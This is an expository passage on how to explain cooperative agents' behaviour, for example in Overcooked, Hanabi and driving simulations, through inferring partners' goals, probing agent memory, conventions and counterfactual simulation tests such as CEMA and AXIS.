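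Baker and colleagues also allowed for goals that change along the way. They describe a woman who stops in the street, turns and runs back. She may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand that nobody noticed. A cook who turns back from the onions could be doing so for either reason, but a calculation that assumes one fixed goal per trip can only treat the turn as a mistake.

### An agent built to make this inference

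Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, built the calculation into cooking agents and called the method Bayesian Delegation. Each agent keeps a probability for every possible allocation of subtasks. With two cooks and two subtasks there are four allocations: two in which the cooks split the work and two in which they both do the same subtask. After each timestep the agent updates

P(allocation | history) ∝ P(allocation) × Πₜ P(actions at t | state at t, allocation).

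It then assumes that the most probable allocation is correct and plans its next step accordingly.

The agent assumes that a cook working on a given subtask chooses an action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(a)). Q(a) measures how much the action helps to complete the subtask, and β is how reliably the agent believes other cooks choose good actions. At β = 0 the agent believes they move at random, so it learns nothing from watching them. At a very high β, a single step can make the agent nearly certain which subtask a cook is working on. The 80% in the onion example is therefore partly an assumption about the partner's competence. If the partner stepped the right way only 60% of the time, two steps to the left would justify a probability of 0.69, not 0.94.

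These agents are unusually easy to explain. As Wang and colleagues point out, one can look up the beliefs that led to an action. The agents also update their beliefs using only what a third party could see, ignoring even what they know about their own intentions. An auditor with the program and a recording could therefore recalculate the beliefs, but only approximately, because the planning is partly random.

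Across nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, pairs using Bayesian Delegation finished in 35.3 timesteps on average. Pairs that began with the same probabilities but never updated them took 37.6, while pairs that updated them but began with every allocation equally likely took 50.4. The first two groups' starting probabilities, which rule out subtasks that can't begin yet and favour quick ones, helped more than watching the partner did. The explanation "It chopped the lettuce because its partner was heading for the tomato" may therefore be wrong even for an agent that tracks its partner, if the agent would have assumed the same allocation anyway. Updating mattered more in teams of three, which took 34.5 timesteps with it and 41.3 without.

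Wang and colleagues also showed 45 people six scenes of two cooks at work and asked what each cook was doing. The agents' beliefs matched people's judgements better than four simpler programs did. People are therefore likely to find explanations based on such beliefs natural, whether or not the agent has them.

### Adding the partner's aim to a policy graph

Most trained agents don't have a readable list of beliefs, but a builder can make the same calculation from outside and turn the result into a predicate. Its value could be "partner probably fetching an onion" or "partner probably fetching a dish" when the probability of that goal is at least 0.8, and "unclear" otherwise. In the example, it would change from "unclear" to "onion" after the partner's first step left. Its three values would at most triple the number of possible descriptions.

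The calculation must not use anything that happens later, such as what the partner finally picked up, even though the recording shows it. If each trip were labelled by that final pickup, the label in the episode with two dishes would be "partner fetching a dish", and the agent would seem to have copied its partner.

The observer infers this predicate to represent the agent's guess about its partner, but the agent may not have made that guess. The predicate also depends only on the partner's movements and the state of the kitchen, so the agent may be reacting to those directly. A fair test is to compare it with a simpler predicate, such as the direction of the partner's last step. If both lower the action entropy equally, the simpler one is preferable because it makes fewer assumptions.

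A builder could also use the same recordings to make a second policy graph with the roles reversed. Its edges would show the partner's actions, and its intention values would give the probability that the partner will, say, add an onion to the pot. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues calculated intention values for both cooks in a trained pair, but looked at each cook separately. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether the partner's values help explain the agent's actions.

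The idea would take little effort to try, but a graph of the partner shows what the partner tends to do, not what the agent learned to expect in training. If recordings from training exist, the builder could also make a graph of the training partner, then look for the agent's mistaken guesses where the two graphs predict different moves.

### Do trained agents estimate anything about their partners?

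The clearest experiment on this is by Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*. They trained agents in small Overcooked kitchens, using a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one timestep to the next. They did not train the agents to predict or describe their partners. They rewarded them for soup and, early in training, for filling and starting the pot.

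Partners differed in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. Some could act at nearly every timestep, while others had to wait up to nine timesteps between actions. The agent couldn't see these speeds, but it could use an extra action to choose which of the two jobs its partner did. To choose well, it had to find out how fast the partner was at each.

Mon-Williams and colleagues then used linear probes to look for the speeds in the agent's memory. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict a fact from a weighted sum of the numbers inside a network. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. They improved as the agent spent time with its partner, and they worked best on agents that had trained with varied partners and could choose the partner's job. They recovered much less from agents that had met the same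 variety of partners but couldn't choose the partner's job.

The agents' behaviour is consistent with the probe results. The agents gave each partner more time on the job that partner did faster, even when the partner's speeds hadn't occurred in training. In another test, a partner who was fast at preparing ingredients was replaced halfway through by one who was fast at serving. Soup production recovered after the switch, and the agent moved its partner to the other job.

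An observer can't assume that an agent knows nothing about a partner it can't see. Some agents that could see only their own tile and what they were holding still made 9.4 soups per episode with new partners of varying competence. A similar agent that had trained with one partner made 5.8, and an agent without memory made 1.1.

The conditions were favourable, though. Mon-Williams and colleagues had to choose the agent's speed carefully, because a faster agent settled on a strategy that ignored the partner and a slower one struggled to learn the task. The agents also learned about the partner's *ability*. They chose the partner's job themselves, so they did not need to infer which job it intended to do. The experiment therefore supports "the agent gave its partner the serving because the partner was quick at it" much better than "the agent thought its partner was going for a dish".

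### Agents that predict their partner's moves

More recent agents come closer to estimating the next move because they were trained to make predictions. Zhang and colleagues' adaptive agent learned to predict the next state of the kitchen as well as to choose actions. That state includes the partner's position, so the prediction shows the partner's expected next step. These predictions were right more often than chance for both program and human partners, and more often for people who played well.

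Zhang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell from the agent's internal state whether its partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training. The classifier became more accurate during the episode. When they applied it while people were playing, its ratings loosely followed how much *Overcooked* experience the players reported. But Zhang and colleagues conclude that the internal state captures broad skill, not a particular partner's detailed intentions.

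The structure of this network also limits what its predictions can explain. The network computes the action and the prediction as separate outputs from the same internal state, so the agent doesn't use the prediction to choose its action. A correct prediction that the partner will step left suggests that the agent had relevant information, but it doesn't show that the information affected its choice.

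In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, the agent uses its estimates of the partner to choose its actions. The agent sees only the tiles around it. A separate part of its network estimates where the partner is now, where it will be up to 20 timesteps later, and which actions it is likely to take. During training, this part learns from the partner's true positions and actions, and the reward for good play can't change it. Its estimates therefore keep the meaning the designers gave them, which makes them a better source for explanations than a state that somebody has to decode afterwards. In one kitchen, adding these estimates raised the average score from 182 to 249. Blanking them out changed the agent's actions most once the partner had gone out of sight.

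Language models can state what they expect their partner to do, but stating it may not help them. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language-model agents did household tasks in a simulated home. In some runs, each agent had to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own. This lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 combinations of model and available information, even though the agents then mentioned their partner far more often. Seeing the partner's current action was more useful and reduced wasted effort with all four models.

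Some of the predictions were also less impressive than they looked, because the agent had named an action its partner was already performing. Szlatincsán and colleagues therefore scored recognition and anticipation separately. An explainer should distinguish them too, because "it saw that you were carrying the onion to the pot" is a weaker claim than "it expected you to fetch the onion".

All four models were well behind the best of late 2026, but stronger models have related problems. *SpatialToM* (Yin, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on what one character in a simulated home could see, know and believe about the home. Giving models exact records of events raised accuracy from 61.1% to 87.1%, but they still struggled when a character's belief should have remained uncertain. They could also work out what a partner knew when asked, but they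 didn't reliably use that knowledge when they had to coordinate. A model may therefore correctly answer "What did you think your partner knew?" even if that knowledge played no part in its action.

### What a probe can and cannot show

A successful probe shows that one can recover a fact about the partner from the network's internal numbers. *When Does Reward Teach State?*, a 2026 paper on agents that have to keep track of a hidden state, uses "recovers the state" to mean only that a linear probe can recover it.

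Raw accuracy can exaggerate even this. If 60% of partners are skilled, a probe that always answers "skilled" is right 60% of the time. The paper therefore measures how much of the remaining distance to 100% the probe covers:

recovery = (accuracy − share of the most common answer) / (1 − share of the most common answer).

A probe with 80% accuracy would have a recovery of (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5. A further check is to train the same probe on arbitrary labels. If it learns those about as well, its success is due more to the probe than to the network.

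A probe can genuinely succeed for an uninteresting reason. In the experiment by Mon-Williams and colleagues, probes could partly recover partners' speeds from an agent that had trained with only one partner and so had never had a reason to distinguish fast partners from slow ones. Its memory probably recorded things that depend on the partner's speed, such as how full the pot was and how long the agent had waited. Probes did better on agents that had trained with varied partners, and the difference is more informative than either result alone.

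A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, because the network may store the information in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. No probe can show that the agent *used* the information it found. Testing this requires an intervention, such as changing the estimate inside the network and checking whether the action changes.

A successful probe supports the statement "The agent's memory contained information about your speed", but "The agent slowed down because it thought you were slow" needs more evidence.

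### Conventions: what a hint means in Hanabi

Sometimes the agent acts to tell its partner something, and then the explanation depends on how the partner will interpret it. The standard example is Hanabi, a card game in which players can't see their own cards. Together they build five stacks, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. A player can use one of a limited supply of tokens to point out all of another player's cards of one colour or number.

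Hanabi players have too few hint tokens to describe every card, so good players give hints that imply more than they state. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a player who is told that one of their cards is red. The player doesn't know the card's number but can guess that it is playable, since their partner would otherwise have little reason to mention it.

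People can work that out from the situation, but trained agents often develop codes that nobody could guess. The same hint can mean different things:

| How the pair uses colour hints | What "blue" tells the partner |
|---|---|
| Literally | Which cards are blue |
| As a signal to play | Play the first card from the left |
| As a signal to discard | The fourth card is probably safe to throw away |

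*Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the play signal as an example, and Bard and colleagues found an agent that used colour hints as the discard signal. They took separately trained agents that scored at least 20 points out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves, and paired them with each other. Scores dropped sharply, and some agents scored almost nothing with any of the others.

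A useful explanation of a blue hint states the convention behind it: "The partner's leftmost card was playable, and this pair uses 'blue' to mean 'play your leftmost card'." "It hinted blue to show its partner the blue cards" is true of any blue hint, so it doesn't explain why the agent gave this one.

To establish the convention, an observer has to check that the agent gives the hint mainly when the leftmost card is playable and that the partner usually responds by playing that card. If only one of these is true, the result is a misunderstanding. *The Convention Gap* (2026), which analyses recorded games between people and programs, includes two hand-written programs that choose hints by the action they want the person to take. Only one of them also treats the hints it receives as signals to play or discard, so a person who hints at a playable card may get a response from that program and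 none from the other.

Training can prevent arbitrary codes without getting rid of conventions. Swapping the colours doesn't change the game, so *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) uses that symmetry to train agents that can't give "blue" a private meaning. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), agents trained this way tend to signal that a card is playable by pointing out its number, and the partner often plays it without knowing its colour. A stranger can guess this convention more easily than an arbitrary code, but an explanation of the agent still needs to include it.

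*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) presents a way to measure how much players rely on conventions. The cards in view and the literal content of the hints give an exact probability that playing a card will fail. Players who share conventions fail less often than this probability implies, and the difference is the convention gap. For example, if the literal information implied a 50% failure rate and a pair failed in only 10% of plays, the gap would be 40 percentage points.

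They also stopped agents from using conventions in particular situations. Blocking conventions in one situation reduced performance only slightly, because the agents conveyed the meaning elsewhere, but blocking them in several situations together reduced it by far more than the sum of the separate losses. An explanation of a single hint may therefore need to describe several related signals, including what giving no hint would have meant.

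### Where the chain of expectations can stop

Conventions involve players' expectations about what their partners expect. *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi* (2021) notes that to estimate whether a partner will play its red 2, a player has to guess how the partner makes decisions and what the partner believes about the card. That belief depends on why the partner thinks the player gave the last hint.

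Yin and colleagues use a compact notation for these levels. For an agent i and its partner j, Bᵢ is what the agent believes, Bᵢⱼ is its estimate of what the partner believes, and Bᵢⱼᵢ is its estimate of what the partner believes the agent knows. The notation extends to any number of levels.

Expert players do use several levels. Bard and colleagues describe a move called the finesse, illustrated here with Ann, Ben and Carl, who play in that order. Ann tells Carl that one of his cards is a 2. Carl will probably think it is the white 2, which is playable, but it is the red 2, which can't be played until someone plays the red 1. Ben can see Carl's card and realises that Carl is about to make a mistake. He asks himself why Ann would cause this, concludes that he must be holding the red 1 himself, and plays his newest card. Carl can then play the red 2, so one hint leads to two successful plays.

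A full explanation of Ann's hint is that she expected Ben to foresee Carl's mistake and work out why she had risked it. But if the group has an agreed rule for this situation, a shorter explanation is enough: "After a hint like that, the player in between plays their newest card." Ben can follow this rule without reasoning about anybody's beliefs. A trained agent might do the same, so the move itself is not evidence of nested beliefs.

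Some agents reason about their partners' reasoning only to a fixed depth. When Wang and colleagues' cooks work on different subtasks, each predicts the others' movements and plans its own in response. It uses a simple model in which the other cooks pursue their subtasks as if everyone else were standing still. Explaining a cook's behaviour by saying it expected its partner to anticipate its moves would therefore describe something the program doesn't contain.

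For agents without a readable program, a practical rule is to add a level only if it changes the prediction of what the agent will do. The agent in *NestRL* picked up an ingredient at once because its partner was waiting for it to choose a recipe. Adding that the partner waited because it expected the agent to choose would matter to somebody redesigning the partner, but it wouldn't help predict the agent. The agent would have had the same reason to go first if the partner had been waiting out of habit.

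There is also less evidence at each higher level. Mon-Williams and colleagues found signs that agents represent a partner's speed, but did not test whether they represent how the partner sees them. Until someone tests this, "this partner usually waits for the agent to choose" is a safer explanation than "the agent knows that its partner expects it to choose", and anyone with the recordings can check the safer one.

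## Testing whether the partner's behaviour was the reason

Recordings can show that an agent usually chooses a recipe first when its partner waits. Saying that it chose first *because* its partner waited implies that it would have acted differently if the partner had not waited, and the recordings may contain no such case.

### Why recordings are not enough

Suppose the partner steps away from the pot whenever the pot is full, and at no other time. One agent fetches a dish when it sees the partner step away. Another ignores the partner and fetches a dish when it sees a full pot.

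| Situation | In the recordings? | Agent that watches the partner | Agent that watches the pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pot full, partner steps away | Yes | Dish | Dish |
| Pot not full, partner stays | Yes | Onion | Onion |
| Pot full, partner stays | No | Onion | Dish |
| Pot not full, partner steps away | No | Dish | Onion |

The two agents would produce identical policy graphs, even with predicates for both the pot and the partner. Finding the nearest situation where the agent acts differently doesn't help either, because the pot and the partner always change together. More recordings would help only if the partner sometimes broke its habit. Someone with a simulator can settle the question by keeping the partner beside a full pot.

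This kind of mistake has happened with real measurements. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), a thesis, describes three simulated pursuers that each ran straight at a target and ignored one another. When they moved at 40% of the target's speed, they sometimes ended up in a triangle around it, in one case for 60 timesteps. A measure of how much the pursuers influence each other's moves rose slightly, although they had no influence on each other. The thesis calls this "phantom coordination".

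### What to change

A test can change one of the partner's moves, the partner's whole policy, or only what the agent believes about the partner. The earlier episode with two dishes shows the difference, because the partner stepped left only to let the agent past, but the agent wrongly guessed that the partner was going for an onion.

| What one changes | What stays the same | Result | What the result supports |
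|---|---|---|---|
| The partner steps right instead of left | The kitchen up to that moment, and both policies | The agent fetches an onion | That step led to this choice |
| A partner that never steps aside takes over | The kitchen and the agent's policy | The cooks rarely fetch the same item | The mix-ups depend on the partner's habit |
| The agent's estimate becomes "dish" instead of "onion" | Everything outside the agent | The agent fetches an onion | The estimate led to this choice |

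Changing the partner's move can affect the agent in more than one way. If the partner adds the last onion to the pot, the agent may fetch a dish because it saw the partner add the onion or because it now sees a full pot. The builder can separate these two causes by having the simulator fill the pot while the partner stands still.

Replacing the partner's policy changes many moves at once, so we learn little from it about why the agent took a single action. It is better for finding out which partners a general description applies to. Changing the agent's estimate of its partner is the most direct test of an explanation like "it thought you were going for an onion", but it requires access to the agent's internals. A probe can help locate the estimate.

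### Changing one move

*Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (Howard, Hawes and Kunze, 2025) changes single moves in recordings of real traffic. In one scene, car A accelerates through a junction as car C turns right. To find out whether the turn was the reason, a program first estimates what mattered to A's driver at that moment, such as speed or distance from other cars. It simulates other actions A could have taken and finds the priorities that best account for the one it took. It then plans A's next action twice, once in the recorded scene and once in a copy where C never turns. In the copy, A slows down. Because the plans differ, the program reports that C's turn caused A to accelerate.

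In 115 scenes from German motorways, the method found 83.5% of the links between cars. Its F1 score was 0.768, where 1 means it found every link and reported no false ones. However, the test treated two cars close together in the same lane as linked and all other pairs as unlinked, so it checked whether the method picked the right cars, but not whether it picked the right actions.

In another scene, the program linked two cars that probably did influence each other, but in both plans it simulated, a car veered off the road. The program can therefore correctly identify that one driver influenced another but misrepresent how.

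### Searching for the cause by simulation

Changing one move works only if somebody already suspects that move. CEMA (Causal Explanations in Multi-Agent systems) looks for suspects by simulating many alternatives. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, demonstrate it on a self-driving car that changes lanes after another car cuts in front of it and slows down. A passenger asks why, and CEMA works out an answer as follows:

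1. It rewinds the scene to the start of whatever the self-driving car was doing before the lane change. From there, the other car's behaviour can turn out differently.
2. It simulates 100 continuations. The other car's destination and route vary at random, with likelier ones appearing more often.
3. It describes each continuation by simple features, such as "the other car slows down" or "the other car turns right". It keeps the period before the lane change separate from the period after it begins.
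4. It fits a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, to predict from these features whether the self-driving car changes lanes. The features with the largest weights become the explanation.

To find the purpose, CEMA rewinds only to just before the lane change and compares the average rewards with and without it. The largest difference is in the time to reach the destination, so CEMA answers that changing lanes will get the car there sooner. When the passenger asks further, CEMA adds that the other car will be slower because it will "decelerate and turn right".

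The same procedure could work in a kitchen. Suppose a builder rewinds to a moment when both cooks have empty hands, runs the partner's policy 100 times, and counts how often the agent fetches a dish:

| What the partner does | Agent fetches a dish when this happens | Agent fetches a dish when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Picks up an onion | 54 of 60 | 4 of 40 |
| Takes the upper route | 30 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

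Picking up an onion changes the share from 10% to 90%, while the route makes almost no difference, so the onion would rank first.

This ranking is still based on correlation, but the simulations can include combinations missing from the recordings, such as a car that cuts in and then speeds up. Even so, if one car brakes and the car behind it brakes in response, both events will tend to accompany the lane change, and the regression may divide the credit between them. Changing only one car's behaviour would then be a useful follow-up.

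Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA in four scenes: the lane change, a junction, a roundabout and a merge. The main causes it identified agreed with explanations from the experts who had designed the car's planning system. In a version of the lane-change scene with 20 vehicles and 180 features, it still identified the same causes. It also found them with far fewer than 100 simulations, and when the predictions of other drivers' behaviour were close to random guesses. The results are good, but the conditions were favourable because the simulations used the planning system's own predictions of other drivers.

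Two surveys compared CEMA's explanations with human ones. In the first, 54 people explained the car's behaviour in their own words, and the researchers kept 25 of the best explanations for each scene. In the second, 200 people rated a mixture of those human explanations and CEMA's on a scale from 1 to 5. CEMA's averaged about 3.3. When labels showed which explanations came from CEMA, the human ones scored 0.16 points lower than CEMA's, which could be chance (p = 0.21). Without labels, the human ones scored significantly lower.

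People who answered questions about trust after reading the explanations gave answers 0.11 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who answered before reading them. This is weak evidence that CEMA increases trust, because the readers had also seen human explanations and the analysis seems to have treated each person's nine answers as independent.

Driving is also not fully cooperative. Drivers have their own destinations and no shared reward, and mostly need to keep out of each other's way. The merge comes closest to cooperation, because another driver stops to let the self-driving car in. When the passenger asks what would have happened if that driver had gone straight on, CEMA's answer is that the car would have slowed down and given way.

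Rewinding, simulating and ranking should carry over to shared tasks, since they require only a simulator and a list of features. Calculating purposes needs more adaptation. A car's reward has separate parts for time, comfort and collisions, but an Overcooked reward may consist only of points for delivered soup. CEMA's explanation for every useful action would then be that it leads to more soup, unless the builder added intermediate results such as "the pot fills sooner". CEMA may also need to rewind further. It went back at most five seconds in the driving scenes, but a cook may be waiting because of something its partner failed to do 80 timesteps ago.

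### Letting a language model choose the tests

AXIS, CEMA's successor, uses a language model to choose what to simulate (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025, *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*). The model has four commands: add a vehicle, remove one, make one act differently from a chosen moment onward, or look up what one was doing. It runs a simulation, reads a description of the result, drafts an explanation and chooses the next test, for up to ten rounds. In the lane-change scene, one language model's simulations showed that the self-driving car stayed in its lane if the other car didn't cut in or was absent.

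The evaluation used ten driving scenes with up to three questions each. Another language model, Claude 3.5, judged each explanation by scoring it from 1 to 5 against an expert's. It then used the explanation being judged to predict the car's goal and next action from four options. The table compares each model's explanations with and without the simulator.

| Model | Correctness | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
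|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness improved for every model, but the comparison favours AXIS. For each question, the researchers reported the best explanation from all the rounds, chosen partly by the judge's correctness score. The models without the simulator had only one attempt. Choosing the best of several attempts raises the average score even if the simulator adds nothing.

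The predictions are a fairer test because they played no part in that choice, but their results are mixed. Three models' explanations became less useful for predicting the next action. The percentages are consistent with 22 questions per model, so most of the changes amount to a few answers. Llama's large gain is less impressive because the judge predicted 53% of the next actions correctly with no explanation, which means Llama's original explanations had been misleading it.

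All five models are far behind those of late 2026. Newer ones would probably choose better tests and be less likely to fixate on the latest result, which was a problem for Llama. They would still depend on the simulator for the answers.

Some of the commands also suit driving better than cooking. Removing a car leaves an ordinary road with less traffic, but removing a cook from "random0" makes the task impossible. The agent would then behave differently, but that would not show which of its partner's moves had mattered. Making the partner pick up a different item would be more informative.

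### Changing what the agent believes

With a concept bottleneck policy, researchers can directly change the agent's view of its partner. *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) splits the network into two parts. The first estimates readable facts, such as each cook's position, direction and what each cook is carrying. The second chooses the action using only these estimates. Training rewards the agent for good play as usual and separately penalises wrong estimates.

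A researcher can test for coordination by replacing the agent's estimates about its team-mate with a fixed value, such as zero, and letting it play. If the pair's score drops, the agent was using those estimates. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* reports this test in a cooking game about making tomato soup. In a kitchen where each side had everything it needed, one pair had divided the work, with one cook bringing tomatoes and the other handling dishes and deliveries. Their score fell sharply when the estimates were replaced. Another pair worked separately on opposite sides, and their score didn't fall. In a kitchen where the cooks had to pass items over a counter, every pair's score fell almost to zero.

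The researchers then replaced one estimate at a time for the pair that had divided the work. Only the team-mate's direction mattered, though one might expect its position or load to matter more. Neither of the partner predicates in the published policy graphs records direction, so a graph of this pair might have missed the information they relied on most.

The score could also drop because the replacement value was unfamiliar to the network. To check this, the researchers replaced the estimate of the team-mate's direction with directions it often faced and with ones it rarely faced. The score fell both times, so unfamiliar values were probably not the reason. When they trained new agents without this estimate, the agents came to rely mainly on whether the team-mate was carrying soup. So the designer's choice of which facts to include in the network can affect which fact about the partner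 an explanation should mention.

The method requires building the agent this way from the start. The reward also helps train the estimates, so an estimate labelled "direction" may carry other information useful for cooking. Finally, the test measures scores over whole episodes, so a question about one action needs a narrower version. For example, one could pause the game, change "the partner holds an onion" to "the partner holds a dish", and see whether the agent's next action changes.

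Correcting a mistaken estimate can be just as informative. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents similar policies in which an expert can correct wrong estimates while the agent is running. If an agent fetches a second dish, and correcting its estimate of the partner makes it fetch an onion instead, the wrong estimate explains the mistake.

### Effects that run through the partner's response

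The partner can also be the reason an action succeeded or failed. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023) give the example of an AI system that recommends treatments to a clinician, who can override them. The system recommends treatment C and the patient does badly. A simulation shows that the patient would have recovered if the system had recommended treatment E. This doesn't show that E is the better treatment, because the clinician might have overridden that recommendation and chosen something else.

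To measure how much of an alternative action's effect comes from the partner's response, one first simulates that action and records how the partner behaves. One then reruns the episode with the agent's original actions, but makes the partner behave as it did in the simulation. Any improvement over the original outcome must come from the partner's changed behaviour.

Suppose an agent is carrying soup round a ring-shaped corridor near the end of the game. It goes left, meets its partner coming the other way, and runs out of time. We treat the choice of route as a single action and simulate each combination 100 times:

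| Agent's route | Partner's moves | Soup served in time |
|---|---|---|
| Left (what happened) | As they happened | 0 of 100 |
| Right | Its response to the agent going right | 90 of 100 |
| Left | Its response to the agent going right | 60 of 100 |
| Right | As they happened | 50 of 100 |

Going right would have raised the chance of serving the soup by 0.9. Changing only the partner's moves would have raised it by 0.6, which is the effect through the partner. "The right-hand route was shorter" would therefore be a poor explanation on its own.

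The last row shows that changing only the route would have raised the chance by 0.5. The two separate effects add up to 1.1, more than the total of 0.9, because in some runs either change would have been enough. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, a 2025 follow-up by Triantafyllou and others, divides the total without counting anything twice. In this example, its method would first change the partner's moves, for a gain of 0.6, and then the route, for a further 0.3. The opposite order would give 0.5 to the route and 0.4 to the partner, so a report of the division should state the order used.

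In a simulated hospital, Triantafyllou and colleagues looked at recommendations that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. Even when the clinician trusted the AI system fairly often, close to 40% of these recommendations had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician's response. Judging the system only by what would have happened after a different recommendation could therefore be very misleading. The clinician was also a program, so the figure is not evidence of how real clinicians respond.

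Recordings also don't show what would have happened in a particular episode if the agent had acted differently and chance had fallen the same way. Suppose a partner fetches an onion half the time and a dish half the time, whatever the agent does. One such partner might toss a coin and always fetch an onion on heads and a dish on tails. Another might follow that rule when the agent goes left but reverse it when the agent goes right. Both partners would produce the same recordings. But if the agent went left and the partner fetched an onion, then had the agent gone right on the same coin toss, the first partner would still have fetched an onion and the second would have fetched a dish.

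Triantafyllou and colleagues deal with this by putting the possible actions in a fixed order and assuming that a higher random draw never leads to an earlier action in that order. This assumption rules out the partner that reverses its rule. In a game with six agents, using the wrong order could make the results much less accurate, while small errors in the agents' policies reduced accuracy less.

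### Effects on the partner's choices

*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) measures how an agent's action affects its team-mates' next choices. In its example, two players have to reach a star, and a locked cell blocks the short route. When one player steps on a key, the lock opens and the other player becomes much more likely to take that route. The method credits the first player with making its team-mate's decision more certain.

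To calculate the agent's Intended Cooperation Value, the method carries out the players' actions one at a time at each timestep and measures how the agent's action changes the policies of players who have not yet moved. It averages this change over the possible orders of play and then over the episode. The method requires the players' policies but not their rewards.

For example, suppose a partner is equally likely to fetch an onion or a dish, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. After the agent picks up an onion, the partner fetches a dish with probability 0.9, which leaves 0.47 bits, so the agent's action has removed 0.53 bits. A second version of the measure swaps the players' positions and compares the choices they would make in each other's place. Actions that bring those choices closer together score higher.

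An agent can make its partner's next move more certain without helping, for example by blocking one end of a corridor. Selmonaj and colleagues recognise that keeping options open is sometimes better, so the value needs to be read alongside the result of the action. Despite its name, the value shows only how an action changes the team-mates' choices, not whether the agent chose the action for that reason.

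The method also simplifies by carrying out the actions one at a time. When two cooks act at once, it has to reconstruct the moments in between by updating one player's state and then the other's. This is easy when an action changes only the player's own position, but harder when both cooks use the same pot.

### Choosing a partner for the simulation

Most of these tests depend on how the simulated partner behaves. If the partner was a program, the builder can run it again. If it was a person, the builder needs a model of that person, and errors in the model become errors in the explanation. Suppose an agent took the long way to the serving counter, and the person would have stepped aside if it had taken the short way. If the simulated partner never steps aside, it will block the short route, and the builder will wrongly conclude that the agent avoided a delay.

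Carroll and colleagues' imitation of human players showed that this is a practical concern even in small kitchens. CEMA's results held up when predictions became less accurate, but that check changed only the probabilities of the other cars' routes, not how the simulated drivers responded to one another. A stricter check would repeat the test with several models of the partner and report only the causes that appear with all of them.

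The alternative partner behaviours also have to be realistic. A builder can force the partner to stand beside a full pot for a whole game, but the agent may never have met such a partner in training. Its reaction might then reflect how it handles strange situations more than why it fetched a dish. Even slightly unfamiliar timing can have this effect, as it did when Gessler and colleagues paired self-play agents with partners they hadn't trained with.

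The safest alternatives are moves that partners made in similar recorded situations. The builder should also make the change as late as possible. For example, to find out whether the agent fetched a dish because its partner was carrying an onion, it is better to swap the onion for a dish just before the agent's choice than to change the partner's behaviour from the start of the game. An earlier change would also alter the pots, the counters and both cooks' positions, any of which could explain a different choice.
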